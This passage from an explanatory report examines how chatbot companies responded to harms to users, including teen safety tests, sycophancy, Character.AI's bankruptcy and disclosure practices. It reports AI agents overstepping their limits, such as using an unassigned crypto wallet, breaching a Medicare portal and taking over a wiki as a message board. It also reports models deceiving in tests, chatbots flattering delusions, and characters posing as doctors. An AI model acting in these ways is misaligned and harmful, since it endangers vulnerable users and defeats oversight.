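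Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the most thorough independent test from that year, is less encouraging. Testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and the rest after. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis hotline, a professional or another medical resource. The testers then checked what ChatGPT recommended to a 13-year-old.

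| What the reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell more, mostly on particular subjects. They dropped from 63% of replies to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, though the share of suicide and self-harm replies with at least one resource stayed at 88%. On substance use, hotline referrals rose from 4% of replies to 58%.

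ChatGPT seems to have partly replaced hotline referrals with advice to talk to an adult. That is reasonable for many teenagers, but of little use to one who is afraid of their parents. The testers also noticed that ChatGPT asked far fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often to check whether the user was safe, but afterwards only 13% did. Much of the advice was clinically sound, and ChatGPT refused all requests for romantic or sexual roleplay.

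The parental alerts often failed to arrive or came late. The testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for between five minutes and an hour, but received no alerts. OpenAI said alerts start working about three hours after accounts are linked, which may explain some of the failures, but some of the accounts had been linked for longer. On older accounts with weeks of alarming conversations, the testers received four alerts in total, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure.

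Other protections were easy to miss or avoid. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat with more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split into several chats. They also used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and talked about middle school, puberty and being 13. After about 1,000 prompts over seven days, OpenAI's software had not moved any of these accounts to the teenage version.

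One tester posed as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. During the conversation, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies was better. It is unclear what OpenAI does with such answers, but a person in that state is a poor judge of which reply is better for them. OpenAI had already learned from its April 2025 update what can happen when it relies too much on users' preferences.

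Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The evidence for particular failures is good, but the before-and-after comparison is weaker. The testers acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teenage settings may not have caused the differences. They did not calculate how often their raters agreed, and they mostly scored individual replies, although tests of parental alerts involved conversations of up to an hour.

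Research on much longer conversations has mostly used other methods or models. Salmani and Lewis put three models under pressure, including GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI lets anyone download. By turn 101, only 28–38% of that model's replies were still safe. These figures don't apply directly to ChatGPT because the prompts asked for medical advice and information about weapons, and ChatGPT has additional safeguards around its models. *DelusionEval* is more relevant because it used real delusional conversations, and it found that newer models still showed some of the old behaviour. The evidence that ChatGPT improved is fairly strong for individual replies in a crisis and much weaker for conversations that last for weeks.

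### Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's competitors had many of the same problems. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI conducted with a Stanford Medicine laboratory. The testers noted recent improvements in how leading chatbots handled explicit messages about suicide and self-harm. But all four consistently failed to recognise other mental-health conditions that affect young people, and the testers considered them unsafe as mental-health support for teenagers.

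After Common Sense Media criticized Gemini in a 2025 assessment, Google admitted that some replies were not working as intended and said it had added safeguards. It also objected that the testers seemed to have used features unavailable to minors, although it had not seen their questions. Publishing the questions would have let both sides settle this.

Anthropic had a test for sycophancy three years before OpenAI's failed update, but the test did not eliminate the problem. Sharma and colleagues still found conversations, including some from 2025, in which Claude endorsed stories of persecution. Anthropic's banner with crisis resources responds to suicide and self-harm, so it might not appear in such a conversation.

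Common Sense Media (2026) reported in January that xAI's chatbot, Grok, did a poor job of identifying users under 18 and frequently produced sexual and violent material. Authorities were already investigating xAI over explicit AI-generated images of women and children. Grok also offers AI companions and is built into the social network X, so the distinction between general-purpose and companion chatbots is especially unclear in its case.

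These tests show how the products behaved at one time, and a good result may be due as much to the age of the intended users as to the company's care. Claude, for example, is meant for adults. The tests are therefore a poor basis for ranking the companies by how well they respond to complaints.

### Did OpenAI act on reports or on publicity?

OpenAI says in its defence that serious problems affect a very small percentage of ChatGPT's users, who numbered more than a billion a week by September 2026. Most people use it for things like learning or finding their way around a health system. Making it more cautious for everyone has drawbacks, and OpenAI has heard many complaints about unnecessary refusals and preachy replies. The company also asks people to reserve judgement on the lawsuits, saying that the first filings often leave out important circumstances.

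A company with a billion users cannot prevent every bad reply, but even a small percentage of those users is a lot of people. Both the clinicians' ratings and the early independent tests support OpenAI's claim to have improved. However, mental-health professionals told the New York Times that the company might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5–15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Some of the harm was also predictable, and Gretchen Krueger, who had tested OpenAI's technology in 2020, said that it had been foreseen.

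Critics also argue that OpenAI changes its product in response to bad publicity rather than the reports it receives. The order of events partly supports this. The company withdrew HH within days of public mockery, while Brooks's detailed complaint received mostly automated replies. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine suit. In *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026), specialists say that OpenAI must first prove it can be trusted.

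OpenAI also tended to deal first with the harms that had attracted the most attention. Its alerts to parents covered suicide from September 2025, but eating disorders only from August 2026. Trusted Contact covers self-harm, so it would probably not help an adult who believes he has broken the world's encryption and says he feels great. Publicity could explain this order, but so could severity. Suicide is irreversible, so a company should probably address it first even without press coverage.

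GPT-5 is the best evidence against the critics' view. OpenAI released it before the Raine suit, and its leaders had been asking about strange conversations since the March emails. Training and testing a model takes months, so at least some of the work must have begun before the worst publicity. But the failed April update had already embarrassed the company by then, and the dates alone don't show how much the private warnings contributed. OpenAI could make this clearer by stating in each safety announcement whether user reports prompted the change and when the first report arrived.

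## What have companion and mental-health chatbot companies changed?

Since November 2025, Character.AI has barred minors from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a stricter limit than OpenAI's. It imposed the ban two years after a 13-year-old user died and after several rounds of smaller changes, and it was bankrupt less than a year later.

### Two deaths and a crisis pop-up

Character.AI lets users create characters and publish them for other people to talk to. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, began using it in 2023. She told one character, called Hero, 55 times that she felt suicidal, and she died by suicide that November. Her parents had not heard of the app. They sued the company in September 2025.

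Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. Her complaint alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The company later settled.

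In 2024, after Setzer's death, Character.AI introduced a pop-up that directed users to a suicide helpline when they typed certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. The company described it publicly on the day news of Garcia's lawsuit broke. It also promised a reminder after an hour of use, a clearer notice that characters are not real people, and models for minors that were less likely to produce sexual or suggestive content.

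The pop-up was simple software, and it is hard to see why an app so popular with teenagers launched without it. If Juliana's statements were as plain as the count suggests, it might have appeared dozens of times in her conversations. It would probably have helped Setzer less, because a list of phrases is unlikely to catch messages like his last ones, which were about coming home to the character, according to his mother's complaint. Only the user sees the pop-up, so it would not have alerted Juliana's parents.

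### A separate version for teenagers

In December 2024 two Texas families sued Character.AI over alleged harm to their children. The same week, the company described a separate model for users under 18, with tighter limits on romantic and sexual content. In March 2025 it added a weekly email telling parents how long their child had used the app and which characters they had talked to most. The email did not include the conversations themselves, and parents got it only if the teenager signed them up, which a teenager who is hiding something from their parents is unlikely to do.

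Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested the teenage version and published their results in September 2025. Adult testers using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes. Grooming and sexual exploitation made up the largest group. The testers were seeking harmful interactions, so an ordinary teenager would probably encounter fewer. Still, they easily found exchanges that the company had designed this version to prevent.

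The separate version also protected only children who gave their real age, since a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would have got the adult model. Dozens of state attorneys general later told a court that minors had used Character.AI widely "without adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

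On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company would gradually reduce. They could still use other parts of the app, such as those for making videos and stories. The company also promised to estimate users' ages instead of relying on the birth date they entered.

The company was under a lot of pressure by then. In August, 44 attorneys general had written to leading AI companies, alleging that their chatbots had sexualised interactions with minors and normalised eating disorders (Bloomberg Government, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*). In September, Juliana's parents sued, and the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots. The day before the announcement, two US senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots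 for minors. Character.AI called its decision "extraordinary steps for our company" and said it was in many respects more conservative than its peers (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

That description seems fair. The earlier measures tried to make the conversations safer, and each depended on a model or filter working well over thousands of messages. Removing the conversations avoids that problem. Giving nearly four weeks' notice and gradually lowering the daily limit was also a sensible way to treat teenagers who had become attached to a character. Some of them will have lost a source of comfort, and others may have moved to an app with fewer safeguards, but it is unclear how many did either.

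The attorneys general criticized the restriction because it applies only to users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, users can get around it, and it does not cover Stories, the app's interactive fiction feature. They also warned that, because the restriction is voluntary, the company or a buyer could reverse it at any time. A buyer might well want to, since teenagers were a large part of the audience.

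Adults kept open-ended chat. In 2026 Character.AI announced better access to mental-health resources for users who mention suicide or self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations, and a way to block other users. But in tests that the Consumer Federation of America published in January 2026, the app's safeguards failed, and two characters supported a test user in tapering off antidepressants. Patients should taper off these drugs only with a doctor who knows their history and can watch for withdrawal symptoms and relapse. The tests can't show how often real users get such advice, but they show that a serious problem remained for adults after the company barred minors from open-ended chat.

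Characters that pose as professionals make this problem worse, because users have more reason to follow advice from a "doctor" than from a cartoon character. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board took action against the company, alleging that one character had presented itself as a licensed medical doctor. The company could have dealt with much of this by finding and removing characters that claim to be doctors or therapists, which the states were still asking for in October.

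### The bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 is a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It said it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and that it would close the platform otherwise.

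Lawsuits over harm seem to be only part of the reason Character.ai went bankrupt. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company blamed enormous legal costs in its filings but conceded that the business was unsustainable even without them. Running the chatbots cost a great deal and brought in little revenue. Other companion apps may therefore fail too, including some that nobody has sued.

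Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale would have to deal with the company's safety and privacy problems. The states had already tried to agree on remedies with the company, without success. They wanted any buyer to:

- check ages without relying only on the birth dates users enter;
- restrict open-ended chat for minors;
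- remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers;
- provide safeguards for users in a crisis;
- stop making misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human;
- let users delete their data before the sale, and train models on chats only as far as users or their parents had validly agreed.

The draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions the states had set, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The judge could still impose conditions in the order approving a sale.

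Users had reason to think their conversations would remain private. Jones describes tests by the Consumer Federation and another consumer group in which a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". Character.AI's privacy policy said the company did not sell personal information for money. But Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and found passages suggesting that the company could sell at least some chat histories. Like ChatGPT's promise to escalate Allan Brooks's case, the character's promise of confidentiality was empty, because a character has no control over where the company stores conversations or to whom it sells them.

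At the urging of the states and the Justice Department, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect users. According to *Keeping Kids Safe*, a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026), the ombudsman will review any proposed sale involving accounts, chats or the AI models.

The leading bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, did little to ease the states' concerns. Its owners had formed it on November 13, one day before Character.AI chose it to make the opening bid, and the contract named no investors. The judge accepted the bidder only after Character.AI agreed to reveal its backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

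By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, and it formally objected to the sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CHALLENGES PLAN TO AUCTION OFF CHARACTER.AI USERS’ PRIVATE CHATS* (2026), the sale would cover more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The coalition objected that the proposed terms would let the buyer resell the data and would not require it to keep Character.AI's privacy promises or delete chats when users asked.

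Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney, which had earlier forced Character.AI to remove its characters, won a licence to some of the company's technology and other assets for $20 million. The court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around December 31.

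The company has made some concessions. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says that accounts of users under 18 and their data will not go to the buyer. It also denies that it is selling data to a data buyer, saying the chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. This is reasonable, since adults who like the app would be unhappy if a new owner started with an empty database. A closure could also be as abrupt for them as any product change in this report.

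But the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors. The states think it has probably recorded many children as adults, and those children's chats would presumably go to the buyer too. The announcement also doesn't address chats from users who were minors at the time but have since turned 18. On safety measures, it includes only the buyer's general commitment to maintain Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards", which is not an enforceable promise to keep minors out of open-ended chat.

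### What happens to the records of harm?

Character.AI has received complaints for years and holds evidence that nobody else has, including users' conversations, messages to its help centre, and risk scores for users it had flagged. According to the Illinois Attorney General, it has also given bidders information about its safety failures that it has not shared with the court, the states or users. If that is right, a potential buyer could learn more about the harms in a few weeks than the affected families could.

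Under the announced terms, adults' chat histories go to the buyer. The states say in their objection that the risk scores would go with them. A responsible new owner could use this data to look up everyone the old company had flagged, see what the characters had said to them, and fix the worst problems first. But the deal would not limit what the buyer did with the data, and a list of people who have talked about suicide, linked to their profiles and IP addresses, would be dangerous if it leaked or were sold again.

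The buyer may also have little reason to study past harm. Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on such terms generally doesn't take on the seller's old lawsuits, and people with claims have to seek a share of the sale money instead. This helps the seller get a better price, which may also help injured users. The new owner would still be responsible for harm that happened under its own management, so it would have some reason to study the records, but it would have a much stronger reason if it also expected to pay for past injuries.

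Keeping minors' records from the buyer protects the children's privacy, but someone still has to decide whether the old company, which will soon have no product and few staff, stores or deletes them. Those records also matter most for understanding the harms that made Character.AI notorious. Jones considers it an open question whether Setzer's chats are still in the company's data and whether it trained models on them. Companies normally have to preserve evidence for lawsuits they know about, but that duty does not protect the records of a teenager whose parents have not yet discovered the chats.

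The states want users to be able to delete their data before a sale, and anyone who confided in a character should have that right. But if most of the people who were harmed delete their data, researchers will never be able to find out how often the characters encouraged self-harm, or whether the pop-up and the teenage version made a difference. Removing names from the chats would not be enough to protect privacy, because people mention their jobs, homes and families. The states argue that such conversations can be impossible to anonymize by ordinary methods.

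A better compromise would be to extract short records before deleting anything. Each could give the month, the user's approximate age, the model version, what the user reported or the classifier found, what the character had written, and what the company did about it. This would preserve most of what an investigator needs without keeping the text of the chats. It would take money and qualified people, which bankrupt companies lack, but the cost would be small compared with sales worth more than $50 million. The privacy ombudsman could advise on doing this safely, although her job is to protect users' privacy, not to preserve evidence of harm.

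The models raise a similar conflict. Jones argues that deleting a child's conversations doesn't remove what a model has learned from them, and points out that the Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. He wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models. If the company had no right to the data, destroying the models may be the right remedy. But nobody could then test the version a particular user had talked to, so ideally an independent laboratory would test the models first.

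### Replika and the removal of erotic role-play

Reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues collected show that Replika users had complained about the chatbot's unwanted sexual advances for years before the company restricted them. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority was concerned about minors and emotionally fragile people, and found that the app had no real age check. It had done its own tests but also cited users' app-store reviews, which were also available to Luka.

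Within days, Replika's chatbots stopped responding to erotic messages, in Italy and elsewhere. Complaints of harassment fell sharply. But many other users had wanted the erotic role-play, and some had paid for it. Companions they had talked to for months or years now refused or changed the subject. Some users wrote that they felt rejected, or that their companion's personality was gone. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forum responded to the distress there by posting information about suicide prevention.

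Luka partly reversed the change in late March by restoring the old version for people who had joined before February 2023. These users had waited nearly two months, and the reversal did not help anyone who had already left in distress.

Luka had tried to solve two problems by removing erotic role-play. People who received unwanted advances needed a chatbot that stopped when they told it to, and minors needed to be kept out of sexual conversations. Neither problem required taking the feature away from consenting adults overnight. Luka could have turned it off by default, let adults turn it on after a proper age check, and warned existing users before changing anything. The age check would have taken time to build, and Luka may have felt it didn't have time once it faced a regulator's order. But it had received complaints long before the order, and it had seen in 2020 how upset users became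 when it started charging for erotic messages.

In 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million for breaching privacy law and still considered the company's age checks inadequate. Luka had upset many of its adult users without fully addressing the danger to children that had first worried the regulator.

### How a charity stopped Tessa in about a day

The US National Eating Disorders Association, a charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website to help people feel better about their bodies. Researchers had designed it to use prewritten replies. In a trial with about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, those who used it became less concerned about their weight and shape than those who did not. In spring 2023 the charity was preparing to close its telephone helpline, which would have left Tessa as one of its main services for people seeking help.

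At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, posted on Instagram about her conversation with Tessa. The chatbot had advised her to lose weight by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and to weigh herself regularly. This common diet advice can be very dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A senior employee of the charity at first publicly dismissed Maxwell's account as untrue. The charity took Tessa down about a day after her post, once it had seen screenshots.

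Maxwell's complaint was much easier to check than Brooks's because the harm was visible in a few messages. Nobody had to read a million words or judge her state of mind. Anyone on the staff could see that a chatbot for people with eating disorders should not recommend a calorie deficit, without having to establish that the advice had made anyone ill.

Tessa was also easy to stop because the charity did not depend on it for revenue, relatively few people used it, and it had a narrow purpose. Users had not spent years building a relationship with it, as many had with their Replika companions. OpenAI could not switch off ChatGPT over one bad reply without cutting off hundreds of millions of people who use it for other things. It can go back to an earlier model, but as the April 2025 rollback showed, the earlier model may have the same fault.

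Tessa's design explains less of the speed than it would if the chatbot had been purely rule-based. The designers of such a chatbot write all its replies, so they can find and delete a bad one. But the researchers said they had not written the advice Maxwell received. Cass, the company that ran the software, had added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions, a change the charity said it had not approved. The trial had tested Tessa before this change, so the good results gave little assurance about the version Maxwell used.

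The charity could therefore act quickly once it knew about the problem, but it had not known what its own chatbot could say, and at first it did not believe Maxwell's report. Maxwell had screenshots and an audience, and a user with neither might have waited much longer for it to act.

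## What have companies disclosed, and how soon?

No major chatbot company appears to publish individual cases of harm to users or a yearly count of the reports it receives. Outsiders have to assemble the record from blog posts, estimates, test scores, the companies' dealings with regulators, and court papers.

### Blog posts after a failure

OpenAI's posts about the April 2025 ChatGPT update are probably the fullest explanation any company has given of this kind of failure. OpenAI published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, four days after it finished releasing the update, according to VentureBeat (2025). Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, called this post "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer May 2 post, which he compared to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down.

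In the longer post, OpenAI explained why its tests missed the problem and said when it acted. It also admitted that it had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. People who noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely that weekend had no easy way to learn that the company had changed it.

The post doesn't discuss anyone the update may have hurt. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects some of the users' reports. ChatGPT endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. Another user said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them. Some of these people were probably testing the chatbot, but 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so some cases were probably real. OpenAI did not say whether it had looked for them.

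Companies also choose which failures to write about, and this one was already widely known. Ann O'Leary's letter about the Tumbler Ridge account is closer to a case report, but she wrote it to a government minister after the shooting.

### Estimates and test scores

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates count users who show signs of distress, not users who complained or whom ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI has also used AI models to search stored conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong, and group the results into themes. This method can find problems that nobody reported, but only among users whose settings let the company use their conversations. The themes are also of limited use to a psychiatrist who wants to know whether other people have had the same experience as a patient.

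Companies publish test scores mostly in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. Outsiders can use the scores to compare a model with its predecessor on whatever the company chose to test, but they cannot use them to work out how often the model harms people in ordinary use.

OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it publishes system cards for "big new launches", but GPT-4o had received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. An update like April's could therefore reach hundreds of millions of people without a system card. A card would not have helped much with the April update, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to report.

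### What regulators have asked for

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into children's and teenagers' use of chatbots as companions (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*). The agency sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Luka, which makes Replika, was not on the list.

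The FTC wanted to know how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, enforce age limits, and test and monitor for harm before and after release. The topics in its announcement don't include the number of complaints each company receives, although the FTC may have asked for it in the orders.

The FTC used its power to conduct studies without "a specific law enforcement purpose". Nearly 15 months later, it does not appear to have published any results. Such studies often take years, but chatbots change much faster. Since receiving the FTC's order, Character.AI has barred minors from open-ended chat, gone bankrupt and auctioned its app.

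The most ambitious request for openness came from 42 attorneys general, who wrote to the chatbot companies on December 9, 2025. The Attorneys General (2025) addressed 13 companies, counting Luka and Replika separately, and asked them to commit to 16 measures by January 16, 2026. Several of these concern disclosure. The companies were to:

- publish a log of incidents and of what they did about each one;
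- publish a timeline for responding, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs;
- sort complaints about sycophancy into categories and publish summary statistics;
- promptly tell users whom the chatbot had exposed to potentially harmful outputs;
- offer clear ways to complain, including anonymously, and test that they work.

These are good requests, and the last would be easy to meet. An OpenAI employee who sent the support team a realistic complaint in spring 2025 might have discovered the same thing as Allan Brooks.

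A bigger problem is that the letter defines a "delusional output" as anything false or likely to mislead the user, which includes a wrong date for a battle. A popular chatbot makes too many mistakes for anyone to log them all or notify every user. The letter limits notification to "potentially harmful" outputs, but a usable log would need a much clearer threshold, such as a hospital stay, a suicide attempt or sexual content sent to a child.

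The attorneys general also wrote that many of their offices had received similar complaints about chatbots and children, but they gave no number. They could publish that count without waiting for the companies.

The letter asked the companies to reply by email to four officials, and none of them appears to have published its reply. Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, before the deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state.

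In October 2026 the FTC went further and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the demands, each more than 50 pages long, cover documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it is unclear how much it will cover harm to people who confide in chatbots. The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, and the public may see little of that evidence unless the agency sues.

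### What comes out in court, and what doesn't

Lawsuits have produced the most detailed accounts of individual cases. Outsiders know what OpenAI's support team wrote to Brooks because his lawyers quoted it, and they know about the "just a kid" email to Character.AI because Kentucky released an unredacted complaint. But a complaint contains the evidence one side chose, and its claims are allegations until a court has tested them. It also cannot show how the company treated users who never sued.

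Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026). The harms they allege include dangerous medical guidance, encouragement of self-harm and reinforcement of delusional beliefs. OpenAI says it has safeguards and continues to strengthen them.

In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's internal documents, a stage called discovery. Companies usually hand them over on condition that anything they mark as confidential stays out of the public file. A lawyer who quotes such a document has to black out the passage until the company agrees to its release or a judge orders it. Kentucky's complaint stayed partly blacked out for nine months. Some redactions reasonably hide details such as a child's name or the wording that got past a safeguard. Others may mainly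 spare the company embarrassment, but readers can't tell which ones do.

A settlement can keep the facts private for good, because documents and testimony become public mainly at trial, and the two sides can agree not to discuss the terms or the evidence. The next family may then have to uncover the same facts from the beginning. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. Families have good reasons to settle, since they get compensation sooner and don't have to hear a dead child's messages read out in court.

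State attorneys general have more freedom to demand disclosure because they sue on behalf of the public. In any settlement with OpenAI or Character.AI, they could insist that the company publish how many reports of harm it had received and when.

### How long the companies took

The table uses the earliest dates available for five of the cases. "Unknown" means only the company could supply the date, while "not traced" means a date may well be on the public record.

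| Case | First known report | First product change | First published account by the company | Delay before the change | Delay before the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 ChatGPT update | April 25–27, 2025 | April 27, 2025 | April 29, 2025 | 0–2 days | 2–4 days |
| Delusions during ChatGPT use | March 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 | About 5 months | About 5 months |
| Character.AI and minors | Unknown, but October 2024 at the latest | Between February and October 2024 | October 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
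| Tessa's diet advice | End of May 2023 | About a day later | Not traced | About 1 day | Not traced |
| Replika's sexual advances | Years before 2023 | February 2023 | Not traced | Years | Not traced |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as a report or a disclosure. For delusions, the table starts from the strange emails to Sam Altman, which were not complaints. OpenAI mentioned mental health in its May 2 post, but only in connection with the update it had withdrawn.

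The real delays may be longer, because the companies may have received earlier reports they never disclosed. The table also counts only the time to the first change, however small. Character.AI had a suicide pop-up by October 2024 but took another 13 months to end open-ended chat for minors. OpenAI published its first estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania on October 27, 2025, seven months after the emails.

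Five cases are too few to support a general rule, but the two quickest responses followed complaints that anyone could read and check within minutes. Replika's users waited years for a response, even though they had also complained in public. Publicity was apparently not enough when the complaints were scattered among many thousands of app-store reviews.

### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

OpenAI already publishes reports on a different kind of incident, in which its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) did something they were not supposed to do. It introduced a framework for these reports in September 2026. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports under the framework. By October 16, the company's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue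 AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

The reports contain much of the detail missing from disclosures about harm to users. In one, a model being tested on June 26 found a cryptocurrency wallet nobody had given it and used the money to complete its task. OpenAI gives the date, the model family and the model's written reasoning, in which it questioned whether it had permission. The company marks some incidents as "critical" and describes what it has changed since. In another report, it says a model left itself notes 27 times during one training run about not being subservient, but it says only that another behaviour occurred "many" times.

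Most of these incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. But it added the most recent one, which happened on October 6, to the page within ten days.

OpenAI was much slower to tell the Australian government that an agent had broken into a Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened on June 19, OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, and the company emailed the responsible agency on September 10. The email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the agency's staff found it the next day. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", although he considered its direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's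 Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI promised the reporting framework after confirming that its agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. It confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It then said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The framework is voluntary, so the company can still leave cases out.

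Agent incidents are easier to publish than incidents in which users were harmed. Many happened in OpenAI's own training runs and tests, so the logs contain no customer's secrets and there is no bereaved family. These differences justify shorter reports of harm to users, with the conversations left out, but they don't explain why no such reports exist.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching back through what it described as billions of agent runs. A similar search of its stored conversations from spring 2025 would also be useful, because it could find other people who had been through what Brooks had. The search would miss conversations that users have deleted, and OpenAI would need strict rules about who could read the results.

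### Privacy, lawsuits and copycats

Privacy is the best reason for a company to disclose little, since an unusual story can identify someone even without a name. But OpenAI's agent reports show that companies can omit identifying details. One report describes an agent downloading 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website, but does not name the website. A report on a user could be as brief as the records Character.AI could extract from its chats before deleting them, and the company could ask the user or their family for permission before publishing it. Publishing yearly totals would raise almost no privacy concerns.

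Lawsuits are probably the stronger motive, because a company that admits a fault can expect to find the admission cited in court papers. OpenAI has some experience of this. The attorneys general cited its May 2025 post in their letter and borrowed much of its wording for their definition of sycophancy. The AI Incident Database filed the October 2025 estimates as an incident and lists a Wall Street Journal report on Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI under the same entry. Google avoided that problem because it had released no comparable figure for Gemini.

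A company's lawyers may be right to advise silence, but silence withholds information that doctors, parents and researchers could use before someone else is hurt. People who sue can often get the documents through discovery, which isn't available to these other groups.

Reports of a suicide can also lead to imitation, especially when they describe the method. Companies therefore have a strong reason to leave out the method and anything the chatbot wrote about it. That reason hardly applies to sexual harassment or delusions, and it does not apply to publishing only the number of cases.

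OpenAI might have helped Brooks if it had announced in April 2025, the month before he asked about pi, that some users were having long conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to reveal the secrets of the universe, and that this could be a sign of trouble. Brooks might not have believed the warning, but his worried brother would have had stronger evidence to show him than his own opinion.

OpenAI has published more about these harms than most of its competitors, and much of the criticism it receives relies on what it published. If only one company released its complaint counts, it would look more dangerous than its rivals, even if its product were safer. This risk to its reputation would be much smaller if every company had to publish the same figures at the same time.

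## How does adverse event reporting work for medicines?

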